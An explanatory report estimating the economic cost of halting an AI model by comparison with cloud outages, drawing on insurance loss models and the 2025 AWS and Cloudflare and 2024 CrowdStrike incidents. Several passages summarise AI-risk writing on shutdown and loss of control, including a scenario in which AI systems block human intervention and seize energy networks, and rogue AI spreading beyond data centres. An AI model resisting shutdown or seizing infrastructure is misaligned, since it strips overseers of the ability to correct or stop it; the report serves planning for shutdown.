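# Cloud outage costs and the cost of shutting down an AI model

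## What a cloud outage stops and what withdrawing a model stops

Cloud computing means renting computing services, such as servers, storage, databases and networking, from a provider that shares them among many customers. A cloud outage is an unplanned failure of those services. Because thousands of organisations rent from the same few providers, a single fault can stop airlines, banks and shops at the same time. Munich Re's *Cloud Outages*, which introduces a white paper by a group of insurance and risk-modelling firms, counts such failures among the most significant accumulation risks in cyber insurance. An accumulation risk is a single event that could lead many policyholders to claim at once.

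Artificial intelligence mostly runs on the same kind of infrastructure. A developer trains a model over weeks or months, then runs it to answer requests, which is called inference. *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq article for businesses on the law of shutdowns, points out that nearly all inference takes place in data centres the user doesn't own. Withdrawing a model means stopping inference from that model while the cloud and other models keep running. An outage and a withdrawal can look identical to a user, since both produce an error message instead of an answer. Estimates of loss are plentiful for outages and scarce for withdrawals, so how similar the two are matters to anyone asking whether society could bear the losses from switching off a dangerous AI system.

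### The argument from dependence

Writers on AI risk have doubted for years that anyone would use an off switch when it mattered, because the more an economy depends on AI, the more a shutdown would cost. In their account, an organisation hands work to an AI system, lets the staff who used to do that work move on, and builds further processes on top of the system. Each step adds to what the organisation would lose if the system stopped. When a minister or chief executive later has to decide whether to shut it down, the loss would be large and immediate while the danger is still disputed, so they leave the system on.

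*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains an early version of the argument that growing dependence on AIs could make shutting them down disruptive and potentially impossible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach the milder conclusion that dependence creates pressure to keep systems running, but that fallbacks and tested transitions reduce the cost of interrupting them.

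In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists societal dependence among fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and rates it difficult to reverse. He is writing about restraining further development, though, and the regime he describes would keep costs down by letting inference on existing models continue. If states could not trust the monitoring of each other's chips, they might power the chips off as a last resort. Barnett expects this to make restraint significantly more costly, because the economic benefits of inference would also be lost. So the idea that the cost of a halt depends on what keeps running is already in the literature on dependence.

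Other sources attribute the same reluctance to those who profit. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, compares a future AI industry with the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, and attributes that difficulty to oil companies interfering with regulators. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to a book on AI extinction risk, says it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. But a developer's lost revenue is separate from its customers' lost output. A firm may therefore fight a shutdown that would cost society fairly little, and a study of outage losses doesn't help explain that kind of resistance.

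None of these passages argues from the losses in a cloud outage, but a reader may easily make the comparison. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, lists a loss of $500–650 million for the October 2025 failure of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A reader might conclude that deliberately shutting down a technology on which whole industries rely would cost more than one provider's accidental failure, and that no government would choose to do it. This conclusion holds only if the two events stop roughly the same things.

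Some related work does put prices on AI emergencies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values imagined disasters using measures that include the value of lost load, which is the cost of customers not getting the electricity they need. In one of its scenarios, blackouts grow longer and more frequent, and some AI systems eventually block human intervention and seize control of energy networks. The resulting figure is the harm from the disaster, which should be weighed against the cost of a shutdown and not mistaken for it, even though both calculations use the economics of interruption.

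### The layers of a cloud-hosted AI service

A data centre is a building full of servers with its own power supply and cooling. Cloud providers group data centres into availability zones, which have separate power and networking so that one fault does not disable two zones. They group the zones into regions, each serving a part of the world.

The next layer above the building consists of the network and the domain name system (DNS). Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, describes how both work on the public internet. Each large network announces to its neighbours which blocks of numerical addresses it can reach, and routers use these announcements to work out a path for traffic. DNS turns readable names into these addresses. If either fails, the servers may be working and still be useless, because nobody can find them.

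Storage and databases hold files and records such as customer accounts, stock levels, bookings and login sessions. A fault here spreads far because ordinary business applications, and many of the provider's own services, read from a database at almost every step. Such a database can be a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops many organisations at once.

AI chips are processors built to do many multiplications in parallel, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). According to figures Barnett cites, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. A popular service needs many such clusters. An operator who stops using the chips for one model can load another.

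The operator loads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from an ordinary file. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, which developers publish for anyone to download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

The inference endpoint is the address where other software sends requests. Behind it, a program checks that the customer has permission, passes the request to chips that have the weights loaded, and sends back the answer. Requests normally name the model the customer wants. Disabling an endpoint means refusing those requests, and the layers below it don't need to change. The top layer is the application, the product people use, such as a code editor or a tool for answering customers' letters. It usually calls the model for part of its work and relies on ordinary databases and networks for the rest.

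| Layer | Cloud outage across a region | One endpoint disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | May lose power or cooling, or run normally beneath a fault higher up | Runs |
| Network and name lookup | May fail, leaving servers on but out of reach | Run |
| Storage and databases | Often stop or become unreachable | Run |
| AI chips | Stop or stand idle in the region | Run, and can serve another model |
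| Model weights | Intact, but out of reach in the region | Intact, but out of use |
| Inference endpoint | All endpoints in the region may stop, whichever model they serve | Stops for one model |
| Application | Stops, with or without AI features, unless it has a backup elsewhere | Loses the functions that call the model, unless it switches to another |

A fault in the lower layers of this stack also affects the layers above, so it can take down a payroll system that has never used AI, whereas a disabled endpoint affects only the applications that call it. Munich Re distinguishes failures of a single product, a data centre and a whole region, with recovery times that vary significantly. The loss from a large outage therefore includes some loss from AI services, combined with losses from card payments, check-in desks and warehouse systems.

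A model withdrawal reaches further than a cloud outage in one respect, because it removes the model from every region on the same day. An outage is usually confined to one region, and a company that has paid for a second region can move its work there. Munich Re emphasizes this kind of preparation in explaining why the same outage hurts one firm badly and another hardly at all. A second region gives no protection against a withdrawal, so a firm also needs a second model, which it has to buy and test separately.

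The table also applies only if somebody controls the endpoint. A developer may offer a single model through its own service and several clouds, and then has to withdraw it from each one. Models that run on a customer's own machines are harder still to shut down. Mondaq notes that shutting down such a system remotely requires some form of access to the device, and that the user must not tamper with it to block the command.

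### Four scopes of a shutdown

The scope of a shutdown is how much it switches off. The smallest scope that matters here is one model, although commercial products can stop less than that. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) needs for its job. A real shutdown close to the scope of one model happened in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two latest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, after an order from the US government.

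A shutdown can include all of one developer's models. If a regulator suspends a company after finding that it has lost control of its internal systems, the older models stop along with the new one. Customers then cannot return to last year's version and have to switch to a competitor, whose prices, interface and contract they may not know.

A workload class is a kind of AI use that an authority can halt as a group, across developers. If an authority ordered a stop to every agent that uses tools, such as those that run code or move money, chatbots could still answer questions. Switching to a competitor would not help the customer, but going back to a simpler use of the same model might. The authority would need a way to tell these uses apart. Barnett describes two approaches for an international agreement. Monitors could look for prohibited workloads, such as AI research or the development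 of biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models.

The widest scope of shutdown is the infrastructure an AI runs on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities (2025)* gives the example of shutting down a data centre that is running a rogue AI, a system operating outside human control. This is technically relatively straightforward as long as the AI is confined to data centres. If it has spread, the measures proposed for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid. Vermeer considers a shutdown of the global internet and expects that an unprepared one would cause massive economic harm, since industrial control systems, finance and public safety all depend on the network. A shutdown at this scope begins to resemble a cloud outage, and shutting down the global internet would be much worse than one.

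### From scope to net loss

The scope of a stoppage determines who loses something. How much they lose also depends on how much warning they get, how long the stoppage lasts and what keeps running in the meantime.

An outage comes without notice by definition. A developer retiring an old model can publish the date well ahead, but a halt for safety reasons may be just as abrupt as an outage. Mondaq complains that the June 2026 order cut off the United Kingdom without warning, but an emergency power would be much less useful if it had to wait for customers to prepare.

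Most cloud outages end within hours or days, and customers who wait get the same service back. A withdrawn model may return in two weeks or never. Losses grow the longer it is away, but a long absence also makes it worth installing a replacement, which hardly anyone would do for a four-hour outage. Whether customers can switch to a replacement also depends on what is still running. After a withdrawal, staff still have their records, email and other models, whereas in a cloud outage the fallback may be down too.

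Net loss takes these differences into account. It is the value of the work the stopped system would have done, minus what people keep by using another model, another tool or their own labour (substitution) and what they make up after service returns (recapture), plus the one-off costs of switching. This is the figure somebody weighing a shutdown would want.

An insurance claims office might use one model to summarise claimants' letters. If the developer withdraws the model, the staff read the letters themselves, more slowly, for some days until the office connects a second model and engineers rewrite and test the instructions for it. Most of the work still gets done by these substitutes, and the net loss is the delay, any lasting drop in quality and the engineers' time. If the office had arranged and tested the second model in advance, in line with Sienicki and Sienicki's argument for fallbacks,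 the delay might be only minutes. If the cloud fails instead, nobody can open the letters, and the office has almost no substitute while the fault lasts. The next day the old system is back, and the staff work through the backlog without having to switch systems.

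## How insurers and risk modellers estimate the cost of a cloud outage

Published figures for the cost of a cloud outage come mostly from models, because nobody collects and adds up the actual losses of every business affected. Specialist firms build these models to help insurers measure their accumulation risk. A modeller identifies the companies that depend on the failed service, estimates what each of them earns in an hour and multiplies by the hours lost to estimate the economic loss. The modeller then applies the terms of the companies' insurance policies to estimate the insured loss, which is usually much smaller.

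### From hourly revenue to an insured loss

*Cloud Down* (2018), a joint study by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the catastrophe modelling firm AIR Worldwide, compares two ways of identifying companies that depend on a cloud provider. The quicker method uses market share. If a provider has a fifth of the market, the modeller assumes that its failure would disrupt a fifth of the companies in any group. The slower method counts only the companies that outside data show to depend on the provider. The two methods roughly agreed for whole industries. But for one hypothetical insurance portfolio, the average loss from an outage of three to six days was $1.1 billion using market share and $850 million using the detailed data.

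The modeller then assigns revenue to each company. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide studied 12.4 million American businesses using US Census Bureau figures on e-business, which cover online sales, goods shipped to fill electronic orders and systems for managing orders. They assumed that the outage would cut customers off completely, whatever caused it.

Lost revenue overstates what a company loses, because a shop that sells nothing for a day still has its stock. Georgiou (2024), in *Triple threat*, presents an open model by Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re (two insurers and a reinsurance broker) that allows for this with a gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods themselves. It also has a parameter for the percentage of daily revenue lost, since few companies lose all of it and a firm with a working backup may lose hardly any. The model deals with malware attacks and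 leaves cloud outages for later work, but the sum for a single company is much the same:

economic loss = revenue per hour × gross margin × share of revenue interrupted × hours of interruption

Suppose an online retailer takes in $10,000 an hour at a gross margin of 40%, and a 15-hour outage blocks 60% of its orders. The retailer loses $36,000 in gross profit (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 15). A commentator who multiplied revenue by hours would report $150,000. If the retailer's policy has a ten-hour waiting period and pays only for the hours after it, the insurer covers five hours, or $12,000, up to the policy's limit. If the retailer has no cyber policy, the insured loss is zero. The modeller repeats this calculation for every company that depends on the cloud provider and adds up the results.

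The last condition matters a good deal because many companies had no cyber insurance when AIR Worldwide (2018) presented slides on its industry database. The slides group companies by industry and turnover, and the share with cyber insurance ranges from 0–10% in the lowest band to 50–60% in the highest. Having a policy doesn't guarantee a payout either. Brown & Brown's *Cloud Outages Insurance Considerations* (2025), a broker's guide, recommends checking whether the policy counts a cloud provider as a covered supplier. It also notes that services may come back in phases, so insurer and customer have to agree on when the interruption ended. *Recent outages shine spotlight on systemic cyber risks*, an article by the broker Lockton, warns that some insurers may treat a cloud failure as an infrastructure loss, which standard policies often exclude.

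### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's internal system for looking up addresses disrupted its largest region, in northern Virginia. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500–650 million, the same range that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* lists. Parametrix continuously tests whether more than 7,000 online services respond, and about 30% of them had some trouble that day. This gives the firm good evidence of when services failed, but estimating the losses also requires assumptions about revenue, which the article doesn't state.

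The length of the interruption varied widely between companies. According to Parametrix, the most severe phase lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes and happened overnight in the United States, which limited the damage. A second phase of seven and a half hours mainly stopped customers from adding servers. It hurt firms with busy mornings, such as those in transport and trading, but many firms that ran a fixed number of servers had already recovered.

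Parametrix sells parametric insurance, which pays an agreed sum once measured downtime passes a threshold. According to the same article, ordinary policies will pay most of the affected companies nothing. Large losses and small payouts from ordinary policies both help Parametrix sell its insurance, so it would be unwise to rely on this estimate alone.

Within days of the AWS outage, CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, published a preliminary estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses. Jain (2025) reports in *CyberCube estimates preliminary AWS outage loss range of $38-581m* that the firm counted nearly 70,000 affected organisations, over 2,000 of them large. Most of its modelled outcomes were towards the low end, and the top of the range allowed for information not yet available. Claims Journal, which describes the range as global, nevertheless opened its report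 by saying that losses could exceed $580 million. Divided evenly among 70,000 organisations, the range is about $540 to $8,300 each.

CyberCube favoured the low end because it expected AWS to compensate customers to avoid lawsuits, and thought that many companies would not bother to claim for so short an interruption. The following month Brown & Brown also reported that the market expected a minimal effect on insurers. CyberCube said the event was "well within insurers' expectations". That statement does little to validate its model, because the estimate of what insurers would pay came from CyberCube's own software and not from settled claims.

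The two ranges have similar upper ends but measure different losses. Parametrix's covers the losses of US companies, insured or not, while CyberCube's covers only what insurers would pay, anywhere in the world. Adding the ranges would count a payout to an American retailer twice, because it belongs in both. Dividing CyberCube's range by Parametrix's wouldn't give the insured share of US losses, because CyberCube's also includes claims from Britain and the rest of Europe.

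Much of the gap between economic and insured loss comes from the waiting period. Parametrix says this is usually 8 to 12 hours, as does CyberCube in Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). Sources disagree about how long the outage lasted. Parametrix's two phases add up to about 10 hours, Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD outages* gives up to 12, and CyberCube gives 15 to 16. The table shows how many hours a policy would cover for a company that was down throughout, if the policy pays only for the time after the waiting period.

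| Length of the outage | Hours covered after an 8-hour wait | Hours covered after a 12-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 hours (Parametrix, both phases) | 2 | None |
| Up to 12 hours (Actuarial Review) | Up to 4 | None |
| 15–16 hours (CyberCube, in Risk & Insurance) | 7–8 | 3–4 |

For the longest of these durations, choosing the shorter waiting period roughly doubles the payout, although the company has lost the same amount. A firm that was down only in the first phase would collect nothing under either policy. Many outages end too soon for a claim. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) finds that 55% of publicly reported outages end within 12 hours. A low insured loss is therefore weak evidence that an outage did little harm. It is also a poor guide to the cost of a model withdrawal, which might last for weeks, longer than any of these waiting periods.

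Compensation from the cloud provider also lowers the insured loss, but the provider bears that cost instead. The compensation may be small. O'Brien and Page (2024), in *Cloud outage insurance*, warn that service level agreements, the contracts in which providers promise a minimum standard of service, may not cover the full cost of an interruption.

### Scenarios for outages that last days

Insurers rely on scenarios to estimate the cost of a longer outage. In Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide's study, losing one of the three largest US providers for three to six days would cost American businesses $6.9–14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5–2.8 billion. The economic loss would be $1.1–2.1 billion for a provider ranked between tenth and fifteenth. Verisk's *Failure of a top cloud service provider*, a summary from AIR's parent company, gives a central estimate of $15 billion, with a 95% confidence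 interval of $11–19 billion. The figure in eWeek's headline, *Cloud Outage Could Cause $19 Billion in Losses, Lloyd's Estimates*, is the top of that interval.

In 2019 CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that a long outage at a leading cloud provider would cost insurers $14.3 billion, 92% of it from business interruption, Insurance Journal reported. This is at least five times the insured loss in *Cloud Down* for a top-three provider. Part of the difference is probably due to the policies. CyberCube and Guy Carpenter used a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio with standard terms, while Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide modelled a market in which few companies had cover and limits were low.

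Neither figure can be used as the cost of a long outage today, because companies have since moved much more of their work to the cloud and the insurance market has changed. Pain (2023), in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, reports that cyber premiums worldwide grew more than tenfold in a decade, to $12–14 billion in 2022. He also warns that models of large cyber losses are still immature and can give volatile and inconsistent results, and he advises against relying too much on one model or even several. Pain wrote this for the Geneva Association, whose members run insurance companies, so the warning comes from within the industry.

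More recently, modellers have focused more on the data they use. A white paper by Axis, Gallagher Re, Moody's and Munich Re offers a framework for assessing outages. According to Munich Re, it draws on the status reports that cloud providers publish about their own incidents, which give modellers real failures and recovery times to work from. But a status report records when the provider restored its service, and a customer may have needed several more hours to get its own systems working.

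Modellers ask experts when data are scarce or don't exist. *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports a survey in which CyberCube and Munich Re asked 93 cybersecurity specialists from a range of disciplines and industries about widespread malware and cloud outages, to test assumptions in the companies' catastrophe models that lack such data. Munich Re led the work and released the results in July 2025, according to Insurance Portal's *Systemic cyber risk remains poorly defined*, which describes the survey as the third in a series. Respondents also judged how well different precautions would work. The answers are informed opinions about plausible worst cases, from people with no more experience of multi-region cloud outages than anyone else.

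The survey found that switching cloud providers during an outage is impractical. This is plausible, since the data a company would need to move may be on the servers it cannot reach. A modeller can therefore reasonably assume that customers will save very little by switching. That assumption would be hard to defend if one AI model were withdrawn, because the customer's records and other models would still be available. A modeller adapting a cloud-loss model to estimate the cost of a withdrawal would have to replace that assumption.

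### Private losses and social cost

An insurer needs to know what its policyholders have lost, while a government deciding whether to switch off a dangerous system needs to know what society would lose. Policyholders' losses can be larger than society's, because one company's lost sale is often another's gain. Parametrix lists the ride-hailing company Lyft among those that had trouble in October 2025. Some of the passengers Lyft could not match with a driver presumably travelled with a competitor, and society's loss on those journeys was a few minutes' delay. Brown & Brown notes that some cyber policies also cover income a company loses after service returns because customers have left for good, but those customers are now spending their money elsewhere.

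An outage delays some sales without losing them. Manufacturing accounts for $4.2–8.6 billion of the loss in Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide's scenario for a top-three provider, or about 60% of the total. The e-business behind that figure consists largely of electronic orders for goods, including shipments between plants of the same company. A factory with a backlog can often keep working through an outage and take new orders afterwards. Economists include a term for these recaptured sales in their models, and estimates that omit it tend to be too high. Multiplying an hourly loss by the length of the outage also overstates the loss, because it values the sixth day the same as the first, even though staff have had five days to set up paper procedures.

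But some of the worst effects of an outage involve no revenue. Donnellan and colleagues describe a battery fire in 2025 that disrupted hundreds of South Korean government systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Ministries don't sell much online, so a model built on e-business revenue would leave out most of this damage, as well as the time people waste when a free service stops working. Parametrix's estimate of $500–650 million could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of social cost, and the published figures don't provide enough detail to tell which.

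### Surveys of downtime costs

Another way to estimate the cost of an outage is to ask the organisations that had one, as Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, does every year. For its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), operators estimated the total cost of their most damaging recent incident, including lost opportunities and harm to their reputation. Of the 77 who answered, 29% put it below $100,000, 52% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% above $1 million. These are costs per incident, and converting them to the hourly rates often quoted for downtime would require knowing how long each incident lasted.

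The sample also leans towards expensive cases, because Uptime Institute asked only operators whose worst outage in the past three years was at least significant. Uptime interprets the results as evidence of rising costs, since the share of answers below $100,000 fell from 43% in 2025. With 94 answers in 2025 and 77 in 2026, the drop is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the costs are also transfers. When an operator pays a customer a penalty for downtime, the operator reports a cost, but the payment offsets part of the customer's loss.

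Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) puts the cost of downtime at over $900,000 an hour. Splunk sells software for monitoring computer systems, and its report covers the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. It puts their combined losses at $600 billion a year, an average of $300 million each. At that hourly cost, each company would average about 330 hours of downtime a year, or two weeks, which is plausible only if the total includes many partial faults in separate systems. Oxford Economics, the consultancy that worked on the study, says in *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) that the 2,000 executives surveyed were asked about downtime caused by cybersecurity incidents. This is why the costs include regulatory fines and ransom payments, though a plain technical fault would involve no ransom.

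A rough calculation shows that the hourly figure is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary cloud outage. The AWS failure affected over 2,000 large organisations, by CyberCube's count, for up to 15 or 16 hours. At $900,000 an hour, 15 hours would have cost 2,000 of them $27 billion, more than 40 times Parametrix's upper estimate. The comparison is loose, because Parametrix counted only US companies and many of CyberCube's large organisations are surely smaller than those in the Global 2000. But most of the gap probably arises because few of these organisations stopped completely, and even fewer did so for 15 hours.

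## Which losses in past outages would recur if one model were halted

Readers can't tell from a total loss figure which services stopped. Accounts of individual outages are more useful, because the companies responsible often publish what failed and journalists record whose services went down. The three most relevant events are the AWS outage of October 2025, an outage at the network company Cloudflare a month later, and the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024. The CrowdStrike event was not a cloud failure, but people often cite it with the other two. Reuters' *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025), for example, called the AWS outage the largest internet disruption since CrowdStrike.

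### What failed in the three events

The AWS outage began when the address record for DynamoDB became empty. DynamoDB is a database that many AWS customers and many of AWS's own services use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of the program that updates its addresses interfered with each other shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October. One copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date. Software that looked up the database in northern Virginia got no address and could not connect.

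Engineers restored the record by hand after about two and a half hours, which matches Parametrix's measurement of 2 hours 36 minutes for the first phase. By then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It got stuck trying to re-register so many servers, and AWS had no established procedure for getting it working again. This caused most of the second phase, the seven and a half hours in which customers had trouble adding servers. The equipment that distributes traffic between servers then developed faults, and people ringing call centres that run on AWS heard busy tones or silence. AWS says the event ended 14 and a half hours after it began.

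Parametrix found that core computing services were largely unavailable in the first phase, but AWS says that servers already running stayed healthy throughout. Both accounts may be right, because an application on a healthy server is of little use if it can't reach its database.

The effects spread well beyond technology companies. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists the payment service Venmo, the brokers Coinbase and Robinhood, United Airlines, and the companies behind the chatbots Perplexity and ChatGPT among those affected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Ring doorbell cameras stopped working and that students could not open their course materials on Canvas, a teaching platform. United and Delta passengers had trouble checking in or finding their reservations, according to a report on Webull, and British government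 websites went offline.

Cloudflare delivers web pages for other companies and screens their traffic for attacks. On 18 November 2025, its network began returning error pages instead of customers' websites. Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a file used by a machine learning model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a program. A database change filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over the software's limit of 200 entries and caused the software to crash. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later, and all systems were normal after nearly six. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks independently, also found that the errors arose when Cloudflare tried to check whether requests came from bots.

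The outage also took down ChatGPT. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case where news coverage focused on how much office workers had come to rely on such tools. But the fault was in the network between ChatGPT and its users, so they could lose access without any of OpenAI's models failing.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors companies' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update to Falcon's detection rules, which crashed computers running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and Mac and Linux machines were unaffected. About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, under 1% of the total, according to a Microsoft figure in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the update did not fix them. *Patient Care Technology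 Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that each machine had to be repaired by hand, and this took some organisations days.

### The CrowdStrike loss by sector

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Ong's *Here's How Much CrowdStrike's Tech Outage Caused in Damages* (2024) reproduces the figures for each sector.

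| Sector | Estimated direct loss | Average per affected company |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $1.9 billion | $65 million |
| Banking | $1.15 billion | $72 million |
| Airlines | $860 million | $143 million |
| Software and IT | $560 million | $113 million |
| Retail and wholesale | $470 million | $15 million |
| Finance other than banking | $140 million | $17 million |
| Transport other than airlines | $70 million | $11 million |
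| Manufacturing | $40 million | $6 million |
| Other | $190 million | $13 million |
| All sectors | $5.4 billion | $44 million |

The losses were very uneven. The six airlines lost about 40 hours' revenue, while the manufacturers lost less than six minutes' revenue. Like the AWS estimate, these figures were modelled by a firm that sells outage insurance. They leave out losses further down the supply chain, such as those of a small business whose software supplier went offline.

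Even if the estimate is accurate, it is a poor guide to the cost of a cloud outage. Parametrix warns insurers against using it that way in the full report, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), because healthcare companies use CrowdStrike heavily but are less exposed when a large cloud provider fails. The estimate is an even worse guide to the cost of halting a model, because halting a model leaves every computer working.

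The published figures break the $5.4 billion down by industry and not by what stopped working, so they can't show how much of it a model halt would spare. An airline's $143 million might include losses from idle check-in desks, missed connections and an overloaded helpline in any proportion. The records of these outages can therefore be used to sort the losses by kind, but not to put a dollar figure on each kind.

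### Needing a model or only sharing its infrastructure

A loss from a past outage would recur if the affected service needs this model to complete its function, but not if it only shares infrastructure with the model. To tell which is the case, we can assume that every request to the model returns an error while everything else keeps running, then trace the service's steps to see whether it finishes.

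Canvas, Venmo, airline check-in and doorbell cameras could all keep working if one model were halted, because their basic tasks don't require a language model. When a student submits an essay, Canvas has to identify the student, accept and store the file, and show it to the teacher. A Venmo payment needs an account balance and a record of the transfer, airline check-in needs a reservation and a seat map, and a doorbell camera needs a connection to the server that relays its pictures. These services failed in October 2025 because they relied on the same cloud region as thousands of others.

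The test applies to each of a company's functions separately, since a bank may need a model to answer customers' questions but not to move their money. Tully and colleagues similarly sorted hospital services by function after the CrowdStrike update. They scanned the public internet addresses of 2,232 hospitals and detected disruption at 759. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined, they judged that 239 related directly to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies, and another 169 to operations, such as staff rosters. A doctor can open a scan without a language model, so most of these losses would not recur either.

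Tully and colleagues classed the remaining 631 services as irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify, which shows how hard it is to sort such services from outside. Finding out which services depend on a particular model would be harder, because an application usually calls the model from its own servers, and a scan of public addresses would not detect those calls.

Losses of features built on the halted model would certainly recur. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, offers an assistant called Copilot that lets them choose among models from several developers. On 28 November 2025, a configuration mistake left one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, listed as unavailable for 2 hours and 24 minutes. GitHub (2025) reports that people using that model got an error until they selected another, and that the other models worked normally. The incident resembled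 a small-scale model withdrawal, because the model had disappeared from the product but the underlying systems had not failed.

Most AI service failures are less like a withdrawal than that. On 2 March 2026 Claude's website and apps went down, but Carrier Management (2026) reported that businesses with Claude's models built into their own systems were unaffected. The following month a fault in credential checks blocked access to Claude for more than an hour, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). In a withdrawal, people could still log in but would find the model missing.

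### Losses that depend on design

For some functions, such as customer support, whether the losses would recur depends on how the designers prepared for the model not responding. The software company Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from other companies' customers. When an outside model provider had a fault in June 2025, Fin was slow and produced errors for 18 minutes, and Intercom switched it to another provider, according to IsDown's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025), a copy of Intercom's status notice. Without a second provider, the disruption would have lasted as long as the first provider's fault.

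Human staff are the other obvious fallback. IsDown's *Fin Performance Degradation* (2026) records that Fin passed more questions than usual to human staff when it performed badly for 48 minutes in February 2026, but does not give the cause. This fallback works only if enough staff are on duty and the handover doesn't rely on the part that failed. In April 2026 a database fault stopped Fin from replying. Intercom restored answers in new conversations after about an hour, but the whole incident lasted almost four hours. Fin's voice version could not transfer callers to a person and ended their calls with an error message, according to IsDown's *Fin is experiencing issues* (2026). No model had failed, but halting a model could strand callers in the same way if that model controlled when calls were transferred.

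Coding tools also vary in whether users can switch models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Anthropic's own models. When all of those models had errors in February 2026, developers had to wait about 20 minutes for Anthropic to fix the fault, according to *Claude Code was down, forcing developers to take a long coffee break* (Warren, 2026). A Copilot user with the same problem could have switched to another developer's model. Claude Code users could still write code by hand, so their work need not have stopped completely.

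The Cloudflare outage is an unusually clear example for automated decisions because the same fault affected customers in three ways. Customers on Cloudflare's newer software got error pages. On the older software, traffic kept flowing, but every visitor received a score of zero, which marked them as a bot. Customers who blocked bots would therefore have turned away many genuine visitors, while those whose rules ignored the score noticed nothing. Each customer's losses depended on what its system did without a valid score much more than on how good the model was.

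The table gives one documented example of each kind of loss.

| Kind of loss | Documented example | Reported by | If one model is halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Venmo disrupted in the AWS outage | Michigan Public | Would not recur |
| Logins | Most users unable to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard | Cloudflare | Would not recur |
| Stored data | Course materials on Canvas out of reach in the AWS outage | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Would not recur |
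| Check-in | Difficulties for United and Delta passengers in the AWS outage | Webull | Would not recur |
| Device control | Ring doorbell cameras not working in the AWS outage | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Would not recur |
| Features built on the model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 unavailable in Copilot | GitHub | Would recur |
| Customer support | Fin slow and producing errors when a model provider failed | IsDown | Depends on a second provider or available staff |
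| Coding | Claude Code users left waiting for about 20 minutes | Warren | Depends on whether the tool offers another model |
| Automated decisions | Every visitor scored as a bot on Cloudflare's older software | Cloudflare | Depends on what the system does without a score |

### When a model sits inside payments, operations or code

A critic could object that the table describes how these services worked when the outages happened, and that companies have since been putting AI into all of them. If a payment company has a model check every transfer for fraud, a payment may need the model. Rebooking may also need it if an airline leaves that work to AI agents. The objection is right about the table's rows, which describe particular systems. A company can move its own payments from "would not recur" to "depends on design" by adding a single call to a model.

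How much that changes the loss depends on the same design choices. If a payment company held every transfer until the model responded, a halt would stop all payments even though the accounts and network still worked. The company could instead return to its older fraud rules and accept more fraud or more false alarms for a while. A regulator concerned about the cost of a halt could ask companies which of these their systems would do.

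Cloudflare's experience gives the objection some force, since a failure involving a model with a narrow job brought down websites that could have served their pages without it. But the software crashed because it received a malformed file, not because the model was missing. Software designed to handle a missing model can skip the step that uses it, and the improvements Cloudflare promised afterwards included more global kill switches for features. A company that can turn off a faulty component and keep the rest running will lose less if someone else turns that component off.

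If models wrote most of a bank's new software, halting them would not remove the code they had already written, which is stored as ordinary text and runs on ordinary servers. The bank's payments would continue, but its next software release would be late. A delay of a few days usually costs little, though it may be serious if the release closes a security hole.

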